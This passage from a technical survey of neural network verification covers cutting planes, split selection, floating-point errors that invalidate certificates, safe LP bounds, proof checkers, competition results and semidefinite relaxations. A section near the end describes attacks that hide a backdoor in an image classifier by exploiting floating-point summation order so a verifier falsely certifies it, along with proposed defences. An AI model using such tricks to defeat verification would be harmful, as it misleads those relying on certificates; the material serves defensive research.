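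For α,β-CROWN on CNN-B-Adv, the average number of subproblems fell from 9,096 to 2,652, but the average time fell only from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds. A GPU handles thousands of subproblems at once, so removing most of them saves proportionally less time. The initial probing took between 0.2% and 6% of the running time, except on Marabou's MNIST problems, where it took 19%, mainly because of a few slow cases.

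More than 90% of attempts to shorten a cut succeeded in Marabou, but only 16% to 47% did in α,β-CROWN. The check for contradictions in the graph discarded about 1% of the subproblems it examined in Marabou and 2% to 7% in α,β-CROWN. The check is worthwhile even at these low rates because it takes almost no time.

### Choosing better splits

A verifier can also reduce the tree's size by choosing its splits more carefully. α,β-CROWN usually picks a few promising neurons, tries splitting each, and chooses the one that improves the bounds most. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates two successive splits instead of one. It does this only near the top of the tree, where a bad choice affects every later subproblem, and then switches to a faster rule.

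Marabou scores a simulated split as ab/(a + b + 1), where a and b are the numbers of neurons that become stable in the two cases. A split that stabilises five neurons in each case scores about 2.3, while one that stabilises nine in one case and one in the other scores about 0.8. The formula favours balanced splits because making one case easy helps little if the other is as hard as before.

With lookahead on the top five levels, Marabou solved 47 instead of 30 of the 235 problems in the NAP benchmark. This result is fragile, since Marabou solved 36 when Davis and colleagues used four or six levels. On most MNIST networks, lookahead changed the number of problems solved by a few in either direction. With lookahead, α,β-CROWN solved two more problems across six benchmarks, and its average speedup on problems that needed branching was between 15% and 24%.

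The simulated splits also yield bounds for other neurons, by the same reasoning as the lookahead lemmas. If both cases of a split have valid bounds, the smaller lower bound and the larger upper bound enclose the neuron's value for every input. This holds even when CROWN-style bound propagation gives looser bounds after a split, and a verifier can keep the old bounds where those are tighter. Davis and colleagues used the bounds from simulated splits in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where they considered them unsound because of this loosening. Davis and Wu prove that the bounds are valid for any sound bounding method, and their version for α,β-CROWN uses them. With lookahead before the search, this version tightened bounds for roughly 25% to 35% of the neurons it probed.

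## Numerical errors and how to keep a certificate valid

The proof that cuts cannot make a certificate wrong assumes exact arithmetic. Computers store only a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation, so a method that is correct in theory can still certify an input that has a counterexample.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues ran into such errors when they applied OptC2V to convolutional networks. Some weights were so small that Gurobi's solutions became imprecise, and some of the linear programs came out infeasible. This is impossible in exact arithmetic, because the values the network computes for the original image satisfy every constraint. To address the errors, they treated every weight and computed bound smaller than 10⁻⁵ as zero. They acknowledge that this solves an approximate problem, but argue that solving the original programs precisely would take too long.

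### What the thresholds do to a certificate

OptC2V's threshold of 10⁻⁵ for adding cuts is harmless, since leaving out a valid inequality can only loosen the bound.

Setting small weights to zero means the verifier certifies a different network. In the MNIST ConvSmall network, each neuron in the fully connected layer has 800 inputs. In the extreme case where all 800 weights are just below 10⁻⁵ and every input can reach 1, dropping them changes the neuron's pre-activation by up to 0.008, and later layers may amplify the change.

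Setting bounds to zero can exclude real behaviours. If u is 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the verifier replaces it with 0, it treats the neuron as always off, although the output can be slightly positive. If it replaces l = −5 × 10⁻⁶ with 0, it treats the neuron as always on and gives it a slightly negative output where the true output is 0.

A verifier could correct for this by bounding its effect on the margin and subtracting the bound. The OptC2V experiments include no correction, so the counts for the three convolutional networks strictly apply to slightly altered networks. The comparison between OptC2V and the plain LP is still fair because both used the same thresholds, which FastC2V did not use.

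Gurobi applies its tolerance of 10⁻⁶ to its optimality test as well as to the constraints, so the minimum it reports can be slightly too high. This matters when the margin is close to zero.

### How an error in the bounds spreads

Errors in l and u are especially harmful because every later triangle and cut depends on them. Suppose a verifier uses the range [Lᵢ, Uᵢ] for each input xᵢ of a neuron, but the true range extends further by δ at both ends.

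The neuron y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with inputs assumed to lie between 0 and 1, has the single-neuron cut y ≤ 0.5x₂. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 + δ, for a small δ > 0, the true output is 0.5 + 2δ, but the cut allows only 0.5 + 0.5δ, so it excludes the true output by 1.5δ. At x = (0, −δ), the cut requires y ≤ −0.5δ, which contradicts y ≥ 0, so a small error in the bounds can make a program infeasible.

The knapsack form of the inequality, y ≤ Σsᵢtᵢαᵢ, gives the general result. The error allows tᵢ to fall below 0 or rise above 1 by δ/(Uᵢ − Lᵢ), and sᵢ equals |wᵢ|(Uᵢ − Lᵢ). Repeating the validity proof with these wider ranges shows that the cut can exclude a real behaviour by at most

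- δΣ|wᵢ|(1 − αᵢ) if the neuron is on
- δΣ|wᵢ|αᵢ if the neuron is off

Both are at most δΣ|wᵢ|, so adding this amount to the right side makes the inequality valid again.

The neuron's true pre-activation can also exceed the computed u by δΣ|wᵢ|, and this excess becomes the input error for the next layer. If the absolute weights of every neuron sum to 10, an error of 10⁻⁶ can grow to 0.1 after five layers. Errors usually cancel in part, but a certificate must hold in the worst case.

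With *directed rounding*, the verifier rounds every operation down when it computes a lower bound and up when it computes an upper bound, so the true value always stays between the two bounds. This works for interval arithmetic and bound propagation. Bounds from an LP solver need a separate correction because the verifier does not control the solver's rounding.

### Badly conditioned programs

A linear program is *badly conditioned* if tiny changes to its numbers can move its solution a long way. Nearly parallel cuts can have this effect. For example, the lines

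x + y = 1

x + 1.0001y = 1.00005

meet at (0.5, 0.5). If the last number changes by 10⁻⁶, to 1.000051, they meet at (0.49, 0.51) instead. The solution has moved 10,000 times as far as the number.

Coefficients of very different sizes also cause numerical errors. Under a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, a variable with coefficient 10⁻⁵ can be wrong by 0.1 before the constraint counts as violated. Very small weights are therefore a problem even though they barely affect the network's output.

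An inaccurate solution may make separation produce a less useful single-neuron cut, but the cut is still valid. Relying on the objective value the solver reports, however, can make the certificate invalid.

### Imported cuts and single precision

Rounding a cut's bound can turn a tiny error into a large one. Suppose the exact constraints imply n ≤ 1 for a whole number n, but the solver computes n ≤ 0.9999999. Rounding down gives n ≤ 0, which excludes every solution with n = 1. According to *On the safety of Gomory cut generators*, solvers therefore add steps to the textbook formula for Gomory cuts to avoid invalid cuts, which are relatively rare.

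Zhang and colleagues' verifier imports cuts from CPLEX, along with any numerical errors in them. If the right side of a cut is too small by e and bound propagation gives the cut a multiplier β, the lower bound on the margin can be too high by βe. The verifier could subtract βe if e were known, but CPLEX does not supply it.

GPU verifiers often compute in single precision, with a relative rounding error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per operation, compared with 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision. Results also depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) notes that in the 2025 international verification competition, running the same verification on different hardware could give different results. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN and Marabou among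 the many verifiers that assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own computation.

### Signs of trouble

Some results are impossible in exact arithmetic, so they reveal an error immediately.

| Sign | Why it cannot happen in exact arithmetic | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The relaxation is infeasible before any split | The network's values for the original image satisfy every constraint | Substitute these values into the constraints and look for one that they violate |
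| The lower bound falls after a cut | Adding a constraint cannot lower a minimum | Recompute both bounds from the solver's multipliers with directed rounding, and keep the higher |
| The lower bound exceeds the margin at an input found by an attack | The true minimum is at most the margin at any allowed input | Confirm in higher precision that the input is allowed and its margin correct, then substitute its values into the constraints |

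These signs can appear when there is no error. After a split, an infeasible program is normal and proves the subproblem. The bound from FastC2V can fall harmlessly because the method replaces inequalities instead of adding them. The cuts from BICCOS may exclude real behaviours that the search has already proved safe, so substituting values may show a violation even though nothing is wrong.

Substitution is fast, and a verifier can repeat it with thousands of random inputs. But passing these tests cannot prove a cut valid, because the behaviours it excludes may occupy a tiny part of the box. A comparison with attack results can also reveal errors unrelated to rounding, such as the original GCP-CROWN formula's treatment of fixed indicators.

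### A safe bound from approximate multipliers

A verifier can get a rigorous bound from an unreliable LP solver with one additional calculation. The method comes from Neumaier and Shcherbina's *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming* (2004), which includes a problem stated in small whole numbers that many leading solvers got wrong.

Suppose the program is to minimise c·v subject to Av ≥ b, where every variable vⱼ lies between finite bounds Lⱼ and Uⱼ. Take any multipliers λ ≥ 0, and let r = c − Aᵀλ. Every feasible v satisfies λ·(Av − b) ≥ 0, so

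c·v ≥ c·v − λ·(Av − b) = λ·b + r·v ≥ λ·b + Σ min(rⱼLⱼ, rⱼUⱼ)

As in bound propagation, inaccurate multipliers loosen the bound but do not make it false. The verifier therefore takes λ from the solver, replaces any negative entries with zero, and evaluates the last expression with directed rounding. It computes each rⱼ twice, rounding down and then up, and uses the less favourable value.

For example, minimise v₁ + v₂ subject to 3v₁ + v₂ ≥ 2, with both variables between 0 and 1. The minimum is 2/3, at v = (2/3, 0), and the exact multiplier is 1/3. Suppose the computer keeps three significant digits and the solver returns λ = 0.334. The parts of the bound are:

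- λ·b = 2 × 0.334 = 0.668, which is already above the true minimum.
- r₂ = 1 − 0.334 = 0.666. This is positive, so the smallest value of r₂v₂ is 0.
- r₁ = 1 − 3 × 0.334. The exact product is 1.002, which does not fit into three digits.

Ordinary rounding turns 1.002 into 1.00, so r₁ appears to be 0 and the bound stays at an invalid 0.668. Rounding the product up gives 1.01, so r₁ is at least −0.01. Since v₁ is at most 1, the bound becomes 0.668 − 0.01 = 0.658, which is valid. If the margin were v₁ + v₂ − 0.667, its true minimum would be about −0.0003. Ordinary rounding would give a lower bound of 0.001 and falsely certify the input, while directed rounding would give −0.009 and leave the input undecided.

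The same calculation can confirm that a subproblem is infeasible. The verifier sets c to zero and uses the multipliers from the solver's proof of infeasibility. Any feasible point would then have an objective value of 0, so a positive lower bound shows that no feasible point exists.

Keil's *Verified Linear Programming* gives an operation count of O(n²) when all variables have finite bounds. The main loss in tightness comes from the solver's tolerance, not from directed rounding. If each rⱼ may have the wrong sign by up to 10⁻⁶, the loss is at most 10⁻⁶ times the sum of the variables' ranges. For 1,000 variables with a range of 10 each, the loss is at most 0.01.

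Neumaier and Shcherbina's guarantee requires rigorous variable bounds of reasonable size. Every variable in a network has bounds, but if l and u come from linear programs, the verifier has to make each bound safe before using it. Otherwise the final program may exclude real behaviours of the network, and the calculation is rigorous only for that program.

For programs without such bounds, approximate multipliers can instead be corrected until they satisfy the dual constraints exactly. *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* describes how to do this and reports that it was faster than solving a sequence of linear programs exactly. Keil and Jansson (2006) computed rigorous bounds for a standard collection of linear programs and report that programs closer to being infeasible required more computation. Branch and bound may produce many nearly infeasible programs,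 since each split removes part of the feasible region.

### Cuts that remain valid after rounding

The single-neuron inequalities are easy to keep valid despite numerical errors. Their validity proof requires the fractions αᵢ to fill the knapsack. Underfilling it can make the inequality false, while overfilling it weakens the inequality but keeps it valid, as long as no fraction exceeds 1. The verifier should therefore round up both the remaining capacity ℓ(I) and the constant on the right side.

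*Numerically Safe Gomory Mixed-Integer Cuts* (Cook, Dash and colleagues, 2009) applies a similar idea to Gomory cuts. A solver computes the combination of constraints behind such a cut only approximately, because it inverts a matrix in floating-point arithmetic. But an approximate combination with the proper signs is just as valid as the exact one if the solver adds up the constraints correctly. For variables that cannot be negative, a row a·v ≤ d remains valid when the solver rounds the coefficients in a down and d up. Mixed-integer rounding then gives a cut that every feasible solution satisfies, provided this step also uses directed rounding.

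In the example with n ≤ 1, directed rounding gives a right side of 1 or slightly more, so rounding down to a whole number gives the correct cut n ≤ 1. However, directed rounding makes some cuts weaker. If the exact right side is just below 1, directed rounding may raise it to 1, and the solver misses the cut n ≤ 0.

### Exact solvers

An exact solver stores numbers as fractions and has no tolerances. Using only fractions is slow, so SCIP 10.0 replaces many of these calculations with directed rounding (*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, 2025). It is the first SCIP release to let users choose an exact mode, and it can generate safe Gomory cuts. The exact version that Eifler and Gleixner described in *Safe/Verifiable GMI cuts* had no cutting planes until they added safe Gomory cuts.

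Even an exact solver can have programming errors. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) therefore introduced VIPR, a file format that records a solver's reasoning as a list of statements. A separate program can check the statements in order with a small number of rules. SCIP 10.0 can write VIPR files for its branch-and-bound search.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, raise three objections to relying on exact solvers for neural networks. First, they expect the solvers to be too slow. Second, the bounds l and u and all other inputs to the program would also have to be exact, which no verifier at the time attempted. Third, the result would apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, which deep learning software does not provide.

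### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers can also supply evidence for their results. To prove that every v with Av ≤ b satisfies g·v ≤ β, a verifier only has to provide multipliers λ. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists the conditions that a checker then tests with exact fractions:

| Claim | Conditions |
|---|---|
| g·v ≤ β | λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = gᵀ and λᵀb ≤ β |
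| No v satisfies the constraints | λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0 |

In the small program above, multiplying 3v₁ + v₂ ≥ 2 by 1/3 and v₂ ≥ 0 by 2/3 and adding the results gives v₁ + v₂ ≥ 2/3. Checking this takes a few additions and does not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers.

A cut needs a different kind of proof. No combination of the relaxation's constraints can imply it, because the current solution satisfies all the constraints and violates the cut. The proof has to split a neuron into its two states. To prove y ≤ 0.5x₂ for the unit-square neuron, the verifier can write 0.5x₂ − y as

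- (1 − x₁) + 0.5(1 − x₂) if the neuron is on
- 0.5x₂ if the neuron is off

Each expression is a combination of nonnegative terms, so the inequality holds in both states. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* includes a rule for merging the proofs of separate cases in this way. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* describes exact checks for learned cuts.

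Marabou already produces proofs of its results. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes each proof as a tree that mirrors the search. Each internal node is a split, and each leaf has multipliers proving that its constraints contradict one another. Lemmas can record facts that the verifier derived during the search. The main drawback is the size of the proofs, which depends heavily on the number of splits, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out.

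The checker has to be reliable too. Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou itself. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports a later checker that is proved correct, the first such checker for neural network verification. Proving a checker correct is much more realistic than proving a whole verifier correct, because verifiers are large programs optimised for speed.

### False certificates in practice

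These remedies protect only the verifier's calculation. Rounding also occurs when the network runs, and researchers have shown that ignoring it can lead to false certificates.

Jia and Rinard tested MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, on ordinary convolutional networks trained for robustness. They dimmed test images until the verifier could only just certify them, then searched nearby for an allowed input that the network misclassified when run. Using 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and five ways of computing the same network, they found counterexamples in 82 of 320 cases, 66 on CIFAR-10 and 16 on MNIST. The least accurate way of computing convolutions accounted for 32 of the 82.

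The looseness of a relaxation gives some accidental protection against numerical errors. For example, the bound-propagation verifier CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard could still fool CROWN with a network built for the purpose. Tightening a relaxation with cuts reduces the protection, because certified margins can then be closer to zero.

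Someone who controls the weights can do far more damage. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori et al. (2021) exploited the way a floating-point sum depends on the order of its terms. In double precision, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 gives 2020. They added a backdoor to an MNIST classifier so that a small change to one pixel made it predict the wrong class. The correct robust error was 100%, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network. Their basic construction also fooled MIPVerify whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK as its solver.

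Zombori and colleagues also proposed a defence in which every weight is randomly changed by a relative amount of up to 10⁻⁹ before verification. This did not change accuracy. About half of such changes permanently disable the hidden behaviour. In a test where it survived, verification exposed it for 98.3% of the images. They offer this defence only against their own attack and expect that others are possible. Murray describes a later attack by Szász and colleagues in which the network misbehaves when it runs in a different environment, for example with another precision or order of summation, rather than in response to a trigger in the image.

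Murray tested both ordinary and manipulated networks, using a formally verified certifier that computes with exact fractions. The certifier is *Lipschitz-based*, meaning that it bounds how fast the margin can change as the input moves. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for perturbations of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ in Euclidean distance. A search around the certified test images found none at the standard perturbation sizes. After Murray altered the weights to amplify rounding errors, the MNIST network was still 98.33% accurate, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. The share of certificates refuted was 2.5% for the altered Fashion MNIST network and 7.9% for the altered CIFAR-10 network.

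### Allowing for the network's own rounding

Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a slightly larger ε than necessary is not enough, because nothing guarantees that the extra allowance exceeds the rounding error, especially if an adversary chose the weights.

A sound alternative is to bound the rounding error directly. If the exact margin is at least B everywhere in the box, and the computed margin differs from it by at most D, then the computed margin is at least B − D, and the certificate holds if B − D is positive. B can be any valid lower bound, including one from a linear program with cuts, but D must bound the difference for every allowed input, not just the original image.

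Murray derives such a D for the Lipschitz-based method and compares the result with GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly that accounts for rounding error at each step. The table gives verified accuracy. GPUPoly's lenient setting includes only part of the single-precision error, so its results are not fully sound.

| Test set | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, single precision | GPUPoly, double precision | GPUPoly, single precision, lenient | GPUPoly, single precision |
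|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% |
| EMNIST, balanced | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% |

The two methods certify different sets of perturbations, so comparisons are useful only within each method. For networks that run in double precision, neither method lost any certificates when it allowed for rounding. In single precision, GPUPoly lost nearly all its certificates on four of the five networks, because its rounding allowances accumulate from layer to layer. Murray's method adds one allowance to the final margin and lost few certificates except on CIFAR-10. Its single-precision figures also rely on measurements of the network in double precision, and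 without them the CIFAR-10 figure is 16.96%.

Other verifiers model floating-point execution itself, but only for small networks. Murray mentions FMIPVerify, a mixed-integer verifier tested on MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. Another approach translates the network into ordinary program code and runs general software verifiers on it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests these tools systematically, and about 3% of their verdicts in its benchmark were wrong.

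Jia and Rinard suggest changing the network instead. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the rounding error is always less than half of s₀s₁, rounding each computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. The network's actual computation then exactly matches the one the verifier analyzes, whatever the hardware or the order of addition, but the weights and activations are restricted to these coarser values.

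## Testing whether cuts are worth their cost

A valid cut can tighten the bound and still not be worth the time it takes, because the verifier could have used that time for branching or for finding better values of l and u. Running the same verifier with and without cuts, while changing nothing else, shows whether the cuts are worth the time.

### Setting up the comparison

The runs with and without cuts need the same images and the same bounds l and u. In the four-ReLU network, tighter bounds made the cut redundant, so a verifier that starts from the looser bounds of interval arithmetic will make cuts look more useful than they are.

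The branching rule matters just as much. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* uses α,β-CROWN's usual branching rule both to test BICCOS and to rerun β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN. The figures for other verifiers in the same tables come from earlier publications, which used different machines and time limits (600 seconds for MN-BaB, 200 for BICCOS), so comparisons with them reveal little about the effect of cuts. Even the comparison with the reruns doesn't isolate that effect, because BICCOS also changes the search order.

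The time limit should cover the whole run, including computing l and u and generating the cuts. If one method needs a GPU and the other needs a many-core CPU, testing both on identical hardware is unfair to one of them. The yearly verification competition, VNN-COMP, therefore offers machines of equal cost, some with a GPU and some without.

Settings also need to be fixed before testing. On the MNIST network CNN-A-Adv, the basic version of BICCOS certified 76.5% of the images, and the version that chooses its own settings certified 75.5%. Picking the better of the two after seeing the results would add a percentage point that a user could not count on.

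### The share of the gap that cuts close

A gain in verified accuracy is hard to judge without the upper limit from attacks. The share of the remaining gap that the cuts close is

(accuracy with cuts − accuracy without) / (upper limit − accuracy without)

On the CIFAR-10 network CNN-B-Adv-4, BICCOS raised verified accuracy from 56.0% to 62.0%, closing 80% of the gap to the upper limit of 63.5%. On CNN-B-Adv, the gain was larger, from 47.5% to 54.5%, but it closed only 40% of the gap to the upper limit of 65.0%. On cifar100-2024, BICCOS verified six additional properties, closing only 12% of a gap of 49.

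Like the shares for OptC2V, these are minimums. They are also sensitive to small changes in the results. A later rerun of BICCOS on CNN-B-Adv obtained 51.0%, which lowers the share from 40% to 20% if the baseline stays the same.

### Why average times mislead

Suppose a verifier without cuts proves eight of ten properties in 5 seconds each and times out on the other two. With cuts, it needs 6 seconds for each of the eight and proves the other two in 120 seconds each. The comparison then depends on the choice of average:

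| Average over | Seconds without cuts | Seconds with cuts | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties that each run proved | 5 | 28.8 | 5.8 times slower |
| All ten, timeouts counted as 200 seconds | 44 | 28.8 | 1.5 times faster |
| All ten, timeouts counted as 3,600 seconds | 724 | 28.8 | 25 times faster |
| The eight that both runs proved | 5 | 6 | 1.2 times slower |

The first average makes the cuts look worse when they certify more images. On CNN-B-Adv-4, for example, the average time rose from 3.20 to 9.64 seconds when BICCOS replaced β-CROWN. If the images that β-CROWN could certify still took 3.20 seconds, the newly certified ones took about 70 seconds each, well within the 200-second limit.

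The second and third averages differ only in the time limit. A run that timed out would have taken longer than the limit, but we don't know how much longer, so a speed-up of 25 may be too low for the two hard properties. It is far too high for the other eight, which became slower. The 29-fold speed-up on the Base network of oval20 likewise came largely from three one-hour timeouts.

Plotting the number of properties proved against the time limit avoids having to assign a runtime to timeouts. The average runtime over properties proved both with and without cuts is also useful because it shows how much time the cuts add on easy cases.

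### The verification competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. α,β-CROWN used GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, and added clipping that year. It won again in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

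The regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 properties. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an incorrect answer lost 150, and speed earned none. On each benchmark, the best tool scored 100 and the others scored proportionally. The table gives the top four of the 13 tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline that runs an attack and then bound propagation, without branching or cuts.

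| Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

Of these, only the α,β-CROWN team lists cutting planes among its techniques. NeuralSAT learns conflicts between neuron states, which are closely related to BICCOS cuts. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, branching and a mixed-integer solver. The solver may add its own cuts, but Vibecheck's developers mention none.

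The α,β-CROWN team does not list the benchmarks on which it used cuts, and the organisers did not run any tool both with and without cuts. The table gives the number of properties proved on each benchmark, which still shows where cuts could have helped.

| Benchmark | Network parameters | Properties | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| malbeware | 102,000–1.5 million | 150 | 121 | 121 | 120 | 120 |
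| cora | 575,000–1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 25 | 24 | 21 |
| relusplitter | 13,000–625,000 | 120 | 96 | 96 | 84 | 28 |
| cifar100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 125 | 104 | 0 |
| tinyimagenet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 139 | 100 | 0 |
| challenging certified training | not stated | 60 | 27 | 22 | 16 | 0 |

On malbeware, bound propagation alone proved all but one of the properties that any tool proved, so neither branching nor cuts could add much. SuperSimple scored zero on cifar100 and tinyimagenet partly because the proposers had removed the images that basic bound propagation could certify. These two benchmarks therefore measure gains only on hard images. Vibecheck came within two properties of α,β-CROWN on both, which suggests that a verifier can get about as far without specialised cuts, but the two tools differ in too many ways for this to be firm evidence.

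A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The largest network, VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allow changes to only a few pixels. By contrast, the relusplitter benchmark's generator makes a property harder to prove by turning stable neurons into unstable ones without changing the function the network computes.

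The organisers counted 1,135 incorrect answers from eight tools, including 955 from Agate, an early prototype with a bug that spoiled its counterexamples. The count mixes false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. It can also leave out false proofs, because a tool loses points for one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, reports a property as proved when its sampled outputs show no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", yet the tool got full marks on two benchmarks. On a benchmark of vision transformers, ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may be right, but the benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all the properties with known counterexamples, so it is a poor test of soundness.

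### Other ways to spend the time

Liao and colleagues found that more branching has diminishing returns on hard images when they raised α,β-CROWN's time limit. Choosing splits better helps a GPU verifier only modestly, judging by Davis and colleagues' lookahead tests.

Tightening the bounds on hidden neurons is the stronger alternative to adding cuts. On the largest networks that Zhou and colleagues tested, clipping, which tightens these bounds, gained more than BICCOS, which adds cuts. Combining them gained the most, so there is little reason not to use both when a GPU is available.

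### Semidefinite relaxations with linear cuts

Another option is to replace the linear program with a stronger convex problem. The ReLU satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ p and y(y − p) = 0. The last condition is quadratic, but it becomes linear if each product of two variables is replaced by a new variable. These new variables form a matrix. For values the network can actually produce, the matrix has rank one and is *positive semidefinite*, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. Dropping the rank condition leaves a convex problem, a *semidefinite program*, whose minimum is a valid lower bound on the margin.

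In the three-node maximum-cut network, this relaxation in effect replaces the three inputs between 0 and 1 with three points in a ball of diameter 1. Each edge contributes at most the distance between its two points. The largest total is the perimeter of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the ball, 3√3/2 or about 2.60. This bound is tighter than the triangle program's 3 but still above the true maximum of 2. The lower bound on the margin, 2.5 − 2.60, is still negative.

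Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2022), in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, added linear cuts to a version of this relaxation that uses one smaller matrix for each pair of adjacent layers. They obtain the cuts by multiplying known inequalities. For example, multiplying y ≥ 0 by 1 − x ≥ 0 gives y − xy ≥ 0, so the matrix entry for xy can be at most y. Their method, RLT-SDP, chooses cuts without separation, adding those for the largest weights first because they shrink the feasible region most. In the MNIST tests it added only 20% of the cuts, since the first 20% had brought most of the improvement on small random networks.

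The table gives the share of the first 100 MNIST test images that the relaxation certified on two networks with ordinary training. Symbolic propagation is a form of bound propagation.

| Network | Source of l and u | Without cuts | With cuts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6x100 | Interval arithmetic | 60% | 82% | 91% |
| 6x100 | Symbolic propagation | 75% | 90% | 91% |
| 9x100 | Interval arithmetic | 22% | 56% | 86% |
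| 9x100 | Symbolic propagation | 35% | 70% | 86% |

The cuts helped with either set of bounds. Better bounds also helped by themselves, so the 30-point difference between the first and last figures for 6x100 overstates the effect of the cuts, which added 22 or 15 points depending on the bounds. OptC2V certified 42.9% of the first 1,000 images on 6x100, and PRIMA certified 51.0%.

The cuts increased running time substantially. With interval bounds, RLT-SDP took 55 minutes per image on 6x100, compared with 32 minutes without the cuts, and three hours on 9x100, compared with two.

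Lan and colleagues also report an improvement from 0% to 82% on a network with about 10,000 neurons. The 0% is the triangle program's result, and it is suspicious because their table lists 80% for interval arithmetic on the same network. In exact arithmetic, the triangle program can never give a looser bound than the interval arithmetic that supplies its l and u, so the two figures must come from different set-ups, or the solver failed. Compared with interval arithmetic, the gain was two percentage points and took 98 minutes per image.

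Competition tools have not widely adopted semidefinite programming. None of the 2026 tool descriptions mentions it, and the leading tools rely on bound propagation or similar methods that run well on GPUs. For small networks with ordinary training, the partial mixed-integer programs of Liao and colleagues now look like a better use of several minutes per image than semidefinite programming.

### How training changes the gain

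Cuts can only tighten the relaxation of unstable neurons, so their value depends on how many of these neurons remain after training. Ordinary training does not limit the ranges of pre-activations, and many of them include zero. Adversarial training makes the network less sensitive around the training images, but only certified training minimises a computed bound, which favours narrow ranges that lie on one side of zero.

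Three small MNIST networks in the experiments of Lan and colleagues show the effect at ε = 0.1. The semidefinite results use interval bounds.

| Training | Triangle program | Semidefinite, no cuts | Semidefinite, with cuts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On adversarial examples | 65% | 80% | 88% | 94% |
| To suit a linear relaxation | 79% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| To suit a semidefinite relaxation | 35% | 80% | 84% | 84% |

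Cuts added eight points after adversarial training and nothing after training for a linear relaxation, which left no gap to close. The last row shows that a network can be easy to certify with the relaxation used in its training and hard to certify with another.

The OptC2V results fit this pattern, with gains of 70% to 110% on networks with ordinary training and much smaller gains after robust training. However, ordinary training can leave the bound so far below zero that cuts improve it without certifying anything. The BICCOS results come mostly from adversarially trained networks, so they may not carry over to networks trained in other ways.

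Networks produced by certified training are no longer always easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained with a recent method that mixes adversarial examples with interval bounds. With 10,000 test images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 images. The timeout rate depended strongly on ε. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.3% for both networks at ε = 8/255, but 6.6% for the standard network and 14.3% for the wide network at ε = 2/255.

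Those timeouts make it unclear which of the last two networks is more robust. The standard one has the higher verified accuracy, 66.0% against 60.3%, but if every input that timed out were robust, the wide one would lead, 74.6% to 72.6%. Better bounds, from cuts or otherwise, would matter here even though the training was meant to make them unnecessary.

### Deciding whether to use cuts

The thresholds below are rules of thumb drawn from results so far. A short trial on the network being verified is a better guide than any of them.

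1. **Settle the easy images.** Run an attack and bound propagation on every image. In the 2026 competition, this was enough for SuperSimple to solve 46% of the properties.
2. **Tighten l and u, then count the unstable neurons.** With 12 or fewer, there are at most 4,096 cases, which a GPU can bound in a few batches. Branch and skip the cuts.
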